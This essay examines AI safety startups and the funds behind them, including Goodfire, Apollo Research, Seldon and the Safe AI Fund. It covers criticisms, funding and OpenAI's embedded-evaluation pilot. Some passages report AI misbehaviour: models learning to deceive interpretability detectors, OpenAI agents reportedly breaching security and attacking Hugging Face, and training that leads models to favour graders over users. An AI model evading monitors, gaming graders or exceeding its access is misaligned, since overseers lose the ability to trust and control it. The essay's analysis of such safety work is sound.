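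The people who called for more alignment-driven startups consider this a serious worry, but they reply that a product can improve on today's safety measures without solving alignment by itself. If a method stops working as models improve, they argue, people will probably be able to detect the failure, which will be better evidence than a theoretical argument. Repeated improvement might also turn a method that doesn't scale into one that does.

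The second answer is the weakest. Users will notice if a tool for blocking offensive text stops working, because they will see the text. But a tool for catching deceptive models could fail because the models have become better at deceiving it, and the customer, seeing fewer warnings, might conclude that things were going well. Hobbhahn's argument about transfer, which he admits his case mostly depends on, is easier to accept for access controls and computer security, because these limit what an AI system can do even if nobody can tell what it intends.

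Critics also think a company could work on the right problem and make it worse. On LessWrong, *themanxloiner's Shortform* asked whether Goodfire's $150 million funding round was a big deal, and one commenter replied that it mildly was, for a worrying reason. In the commenter's view, Goodfire's whole offer is to measure misalignment by looking inside a model and then train the model against that measurement.

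Suppose a detector finds a pattern in the model's internal activity that usually accompanies lying, and training penalises the model whenever the pattern appears. The model might become honest, or it might keep lying in a way that doesn't produce the pattern, and then the detector would no longer work. The commenter's claim that Goodfire would make interpretability harder overall is a guess about the company's plans, and other people in the field disagree. Hobbhahn, for example, lists Goodfire among the companies building useful safety products. But the criticism applies to any safety test that AI companies can buy, because the buyer can use it to train a model as well as to check one.

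### Racing

A commenter on Mawby and Landes's essay for BlueDot feared that companies would use safety improvements to justify faster releases. Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a company releases one a year. If it buys a safety tool that halves the risk per model and then releases two models a year, the annual risk is still about 2%, but more powerful models arrive sooner. The commenter thinks that the difficulty of making AI work properly, including misalignment, is an important brake on its development, and that removing this brake would also help governments and companies use AI for surveillance and manipulation.

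In reply, the BlueDot side doubted that AI companies need alignment research to justify racing, since they have money, appeals to national security and a general preference for building things. It said more reliable AI might make it slightly harder to win public support for a pause, but probably wouldn't change the technology's course much.

This is a fair answer about motives, but a company that wants to race still has to sell what it builds, and customers won't give an unreliable agent access to their bank accounts. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay who was considering building safety monitors said they might simply be "things that make AI more reliable" for business, which would lead people to deploy more AI and make developing it more profitable. The commenter's test was whether an AI company that cared about safety only to make money might build the same product.

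Hobbhahn agreed that good monitors could make commercial AI more capable and effective. But he thought monitors were unlikely to advance the most powerful models, because AI companies already have hundreds of employees working full-time on that. He judged the risk low and the benefits high. The commenter replied that not all of those employees work on monitors, so a startup could still contribute something they don't.

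Investors can't easily dismiss this objection, because it follows from their own case. Ralston writes that unless someone reduces AI's risks, "the acceleration everyone wants will stall". If he is right, safety companies will speed up AI. So far, though, businesses have mostly adopted AI quickly whether or not they trust it. If that continues, safety companies will speed up AI less, but they will also have a weaker sales pitch.

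The objection also applies more to some products than to others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the harmful exceptions usually try to build very powerful AI or speed up AI research. He also thinks that people who worry about AGI are unusually likely to start such companies, because their main commercial advantage is expecting AGI before others do. By this standard, tamper-proof hardware and pathogen detection look fairly safe, while tools for automating research need much more scrutiny, even if the research is about safety.

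### Mission drift

Critics of for-profit safety work often cite OpenAI. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit committed to safe AI and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024 it had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. Anthropic is a less clear example. In 2022 its co-founder Dario Amodei said Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art to study their dangers, but shouldn't race ahead of other developers. By early 2026 investors valued the company at $380 billion, and it now sells some of the most capable models in the world.

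One commenter on the BlueDot essay concluded that AI safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". The reply was that there are too few examples to establish a pattern, and that Anthropic has also used its position to argue for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards, with a $200 million contract at stake. The contract was small for Anthropic, but the government also threatened to label the company a supply chain risk, which could have cost it much more.

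In the 2025 LessWrong discussion, a commenter claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had been net negative, as far as they could tell. They later narrowed this to companies building general-purpose frontier models, and said that narrow AI companies with almost no chance of accelerating AGI were probably good for the world. Another commenter had been about to mention Haize Labs and Gray Swan, which make models harder to jailbreak.

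Frontier developers can reasonably be treated as a special case, because they need billions of dollars for computing power and can raise it only by promising better models. A company that audits hospital AI doesn't need that kind of money. Even so, Hobbhahn describes several ways a smaller company might drift away from safety work. It might sell safety evaluations to AI companies, which then ask for capability evaluations and training environments (simulated tasks that teach agents new skills) and pay more for them. It might build a safety monitor and find that customers prefer to use it to measure performance. Or it might find that AI companies are too small a market, and turn to ordinary businesses whose problems have little to do with AGI.

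Hobbhahn worries about his own reasoning here. Each step has a plausible excuse, for example that the extra revenue will pay for more safety work, and sometimes the excuse is true. One supporter of safety founders knew of only two startups from the AI safety community that sell training environments, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. This suggests the worst kind of drift is rare, although many of the 150 are young and many are nonprofits, which face different pressures.

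Mawby and Landes go further and argue that mission drift is "often a feature rather than a bug" if the original mission was bad. That is sensible advice about products. However, no one can tell from sales figures whether a mission was mistaken or was important but had no paying customers.

Lionheart can't use the special-case defence for Anthropic, its best-known holding, because Anthropic is one of the special cases. If its portfolio page is right, Lionheart gains when Anthropic becomes more valuable, which depends mainly on selling more capable models. The size of its stake is unknown, so it may have little at risk and probably has no say in how Anthropic behaves, but it still has a financial reason to see Anthropic's growth as good for safety. A commenter on *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an EA Forum post about companies that exaggerate how safe they are, accused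 a significant group within AI safety of defending the largest AI companies partly because its members benefit financially. The comment wasn't about Lionheart, but a fund with Anthropic shares should expect the same suspicion.

There is also an argument for holding such shares. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who gives heavily to AI safety, has pointed out that he can donate more when his wealth grows, and that his donations are more needed if AI progresses quickly. His investments therefore pay off when the money is most useful. This argument applies to Lionheart only if the fund or its investors put the gains back into safety. Lionheart could answer much of the criticism by publishing the size of its stake and saying where any profits will go.

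### Breadth

An EA Forum user included def/acc, then a new programme, in a guide to AI safety entrepreneurship, but warned that it would produce many kinds of startup. Some might reduce existential risk. Others might make autonomous weapons or medical diagnosis software, which the user thought generally wouldn't increase existential risk but might not reduce it either.

Clifford never promised that def/acc would be narrower. He writes that it "isn't (just) about technology for the military", which leaves room for military companies. He also says he is proud that Entrepreneurs First backed AI for cancer screening, though it did so before def/acc. A diagnostic company would disappoint the guide's compiler but might suit an investor who wants technology that protects people. The confusion arises when donors or founders count everything def/acc produces as AI safety.

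Ralston's fund is nearly as broad. In his launch post, he says he is interested in anything related to AI safety or security, which for him includes tools for spotting disinformation and for negotiating trade deals. According to Superscout's investor directory entry *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, the fund also looks for educational products that build social and emotional resilience.

Superscout reports that Ralston's fund avoids investing in fully autonomous weapons, a limit that Clifford's post doesn't set. The rule might still allow investment in a drone that picks its own targets but waits for a person to approve each strike, since that drone isn't "fully" autonomous. The rule also doesn't require the fund's other companies to reduce any serious risk, so a tool for negotiating trade deals would be allowed.

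Habryka sees nothing wrong with companies like that. He doesn't think everything people do has to be good for AI safety in particular, and he points out that most companies improve the world by solving their customers' problems. He considers it fairly easy for a technology startup with reasonable people in charge to avoid harm, but he calls whether a company is "substantially positive on safety" a very different question. That question is the one that matters to someone who chooses a safety fund over an ordinary one.

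## What the funded companies have achieved and how much the funds added

Companies and their investors publish plenty about the money they raise and a fair amount about their customers, but very little evidence of whether their work has made AI systems less dangerous.

### Money

Goodfire is the clearest financial success. B Capital led its $150 million round in February 2026, and Juniper joined alongside Lightspeed, Menlo Ventures, Salesforce Ventures and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That summer, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How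 AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly declined to be acquired because it thought it could be more valuable another way.

Venture funds need prices like that. At $5 billion, a stake of half a per cent would be worth $25 million, more than eight times what the fund in the earlier example spent on all 30 of its companies. But Goodfire's investors have not received that money. The sale would also have made Goodfire part of a company whose models it now examines, so the most profitable outcome for a safety fund may not be the best one for safety.

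Apollo Research previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles donations and legal affairs for a project. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation and had raised a seed round led by the venture firm 50Y, with Juniper and the Safe AI Fund taking part. Apollo didn't disclose the amount, but it said investors had offered more than it accepted. It also bought its intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer.

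Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, holds the seat. Apollo will reserve a second seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors would hold a third of the seats either way, so they could object to a decision but would need other directors' votes to stop it.

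Seldon Labs says the companies in its first batch raised more than $10 million between them. Such funding shows that investors expect the companies to grow, and some of those investors have no particular interest in safety.

### Customers

Companies from Seldon's first batch also won contracts with xAI and Anthropic. Seldon does not say what the contracts are worth or what the two developers bought, so they could be small trials or a lasting source of income. Goodfire lists the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners but does not say how much each of them pays. Still, a startup that sells to AI developers has at least reached the people whose decisions matter most, because they control the most powerful models.

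OpenAI gave two startups funded by Juniper, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a more prominent role in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them, along with the nonprofits METR and Transluce, as the organisations whose staff would work inside the company. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

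Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use of its models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training runs.

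OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and request publication delays. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. Readers could therefore be left with a conclusion they can't check. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

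Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, called the four assessors' scopes very narrow. Von Arx said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

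Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, also complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. These complaints are some evidence against the fear that a for-profit assessor will keep quiet to please an AI developer, although what Apollo publishes at the end of the pilot will be a better test.

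Outsiders have less reason to treat Goodfire as an independent check. The main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It could still make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a public report would.

Legal form seems to have mattered little, judging by the nonprofits. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve its embedded staff, can request redactions, and has barred it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Being chosen suggests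 that Apollo and Goodfire are good at what they do, but organisations evidently didn't need venture capital to be chosen.

### Risk

The published results mostly measure things other than reduced risk. Good evidence of reduced risk might be that an AI developer delayed a release because of a startup's finding, or that a monitoring tool caught a known share of staged sabotage attempts in a customer's systems.

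Goodfire used interpretability to guide the training of a language model and halved its hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It also studied a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Fewer hallucinations make a model more reliable, but it could still pursue aims its developers didn't intend. The biomarkers may help patients, which is a benefit to medicine rather than to AI safety.

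Apollo's research deals more directly with the dangers that worry people in AI safety. With OpenAI, it tested training intended to prevent scheming and found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what their graders prefer over what users ask for. OpenAI could use this finding to train models differently, but it reduces risk only if OpenAI or someone else acts on it. A fair record of Apollo's impact would therefore have to track whether each result changed developers' decisions.

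Seldon's second batch had six teams. In its notice for the batch's demo day in April 2026, Seldon Lab advertised monitoring techniques that outperform Opus, one of Anthropic's models, at 1% of the cost. If that holds up in practice, companies could afford to monitor far more of what their agents do. But the notice doesn't describe the test behind the comparison, and a tool can beat Opus at spotting routine errors while missing deliberate deception. Seldon says one of the likeliest ways its programme could fail is that its companies drift away from safety-critical problems. If that happened, it expects the batch would still produce competent teams, but with less impact.

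### The Catalyze and def/acc cohorts

Catalyze published a list of all eleven organisations in its pilot programme, which makes it easier to see what happened to them after the publicity. Later events are on record for three of them.

Two of the three, Ronak Mehta's Lyra Research and a then-unnamed company founded by Jacques Thibodeau, merged. Both wanted to automate AI safety research, and their founders teamed up during the programme, according to Mehta and Thibodeau. They had separately been looking for $100,000 and $400,000. The merged organisation, Coordinal Research, announced that it had received its first $10,000 from a proposal on Manifund. It also applied as a company to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that didn't fund companies. The founders had meanwhile switched to a nonprofit, but they told the fund too late and had to wait for the next round. Coordinal ran as a startup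 until the autumn of 2025, and its research platform didn't succeed in the form Mehta had planned.

Luthien, which builds tools for controlling AI systems that may be working against their users, was a nonprofit when it left Catalyze. It later became a public benefit corporation, partly because, according to Luthien, Seldon's second batch accepted only for-profits, and partly because grants were arriving too slowly for the market it hoped to shape. Its founders hold shares with seven times the usual voting rights. The charter also allows an outside guardian of the mission to appoint a director, but the founders have postponed this without setting a deadline.

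Later funders were less flexible than Catalyze about legal form. One organisation missed a funding round because it had applied as a company, and another became a company to join an accelerator.

Two of the other eight organisations, TamperSec and Netholabs, were companies when they left the programme. TamperSec had built two versions of its secure enclosure and hoped to have a product ready for sale in 2025. Netholabs was recording the brain activity of mice as a step towards emulating whole brains, work that is far from yielding a product a bank could use to make its chatbot safer. The remaining six were nonprofits or leaned that way. They included More Light, which protects insiders who speak out about AI companies, and AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for AI companies' employees. Catalyze Impact's list describes all eleven soon after the programme, so it doesn't show how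 many survived. The merger and Coordinal's failure seem to leave at most nine organisations.

The results of the def/acc cohort at Entrepreneurs First are harder to trace. Prince and Josh, who were interns there in 2025, write that the cohort created companies building defensive technologies, but they don't name any. Microsoft offered the cohort's startups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits, but the offer doesn't show what they achieved. TamperSec is the only company in these programmes' records that credits def/acc, and it credits its other backers in the same sentence.

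Clifford, who has since become Anthropic's head of international affairs, says that companies built at Entrepreneurs First are now worth more than $16 billion. That figure covers the firm's whole history, not just the one cohort in 2024, and a high valuation wouldn't show that the cohort had defended anyone.

### What the funds changed

The credit the funds deserve depends on their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Even a full record of the companies' achievements wouldn't be enough to measure it. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who works on AI safety in France, asked Seldon about this difference on the Manifund page where Seldon had described its first batch's success.

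Kran wrote that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment in the companies' rounds, and that Workshop Labs had independently reported that Seldon led to its successful round. Seldon also helped companies re-incorporate, find more viable business models, hire people and understand investors, he wrote. It blocked a "predatory investor" who, he estimated, may have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission two years later. Kran conceded that Seldon had less influence on the companies' strategy, because the founders had strong opinions, which he thought were usually good.

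The $565,000 is less than 6% of the $10 million that the batch raised. Seldon's full contribution could be much larger, since Kran listed Workshop Labs' round separately and gave no amount for it. Blocking the investor might have mattered more than the money. But nobody can observe what that investor would have done, and the 40% is Kran's guess.

Kran also claimed that Seldon's counterfactual impact seemed "radically higher" than that of an equivalent nonprofit accelerator, because its companies will operate on a larger scale. But that scale adds to Seldon's impact only if the companies would have acted differently without Seldon. His concession about strategy therefore weakens the claim, although Seldon's help with a company's survival or legal form could still have large effects later.

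Apollo's seed round raises the same problem for Juniper and the Safe AI Fund. Suppose a company wants $5 million, investors offer $7 million, and a safety fund supplies $500,000 of what the company accepts. If the fund had not invested, another investor would have supplied that $500,000, so the fund has added no money. It may still have helped if the replacement investor would have pushed the company towards less useful products. This is probably the best argument for safety-focused investors joining popular rounds.

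Apollo was also well established before the round. It published its tests of anti-scheming training with OpenAI in September 2025, four months earlier, while it was still under its fiscal sponsor. The new investors can take some credit if its product team does well, but little for the reputation that led OpenAI to work with Apollo.

Overlapping portfolios make the funds' claims even harder to combine. At least six companies, including Apollo and Luthien, have links to two of the six organisations, so adding the portfolios together would count those companies twice.

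Even after the count is corrected, backers' separate estimates of their impact can add up to too much or too little. Suppose a startup needs both an accelerator and a seed fund to survive. Each can truthfully claim to have saved it, so their claims add up to two companies when only one exists. If either backer would have been enough, neither made a difference on its own, and their separate impacts add up to zero, even though the startup would have failed with neither. The funds could avoid this by estimating their joint effect first and then dividing the credit.

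A fair comparison would start with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Some of the people Catalyze rejected for its pilot must have been nearly as promising as those it accepted. Two years later, someone could record who in each group was still working on safety, what they had built, and who used it. Comparing Seldon's companies with average startups would be much less informative, because Seldon picks founders who already look likely to succeed. For Juniper, the natural comparison is with similar safety startups that raised the same amount from ordinary investors.

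Small numbers would still be a problem. With ten accepted and ten rejected teams, for example, five of the accepted teams might survive and only three of the rejected ones. A gap at least that large in the accepted teams' favour would turn up about a third of the time even if acceptance made no difference. To learn much, several programmes would have to pool years of records and agree on what counts as success. Otherwise they would probably measure money raised, because it is the easiest to count.

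### The Safe AI Fund changes course

By August 2026 the team at Ralston's Safe AI Fund had become "a little less optimistic" that it was making a difference, TIME reported, and the fund had begun to focus more on catastrophic risks. Ralston also launched a nonprofit that year to help develop the Bio Action Plan, which calls for $2.5 billion in philanthropic money to defend against pathogens and pandemics as AI makes biological engineering easier.

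This could mean the venture model had reached its limit. Ralston had argued that philanthropy wouldn't grow enough to make AI safe, but the biosecurity plan depends on philanthropy. The plan asks for more than 800 times the total of 30 standard cheques from his fund. Protection against a pandemic is also hard to sell, even with patient investors, because people benefit from it without paying.

Alternatively, Ralston may have chosen better targets. He had asked for early warning of new pathogens when he launched the fund, and he had always said that for-profit companies couldn't deal with every danger. The fund hasn't closed. An investor who decides that protecting small businesses from hackers does little to prevent a catastrophe can look for more relevant companies, and can ask donors to pay where there are no customers. "I kind of have a hammer," Ralston joked to TIME about his 12 years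 at Y Combinator, but a nonprofit is at least a different approach from a startup.

Which reading is right depends on why the team lost confidence, which the profile doesn't explain. If the fund's companies couldn't find customers, that would count against Ralston's claim that safety can pay for itself. The critics who think customers pay for the wrong things would have the better case if the companies sold well but changed little.
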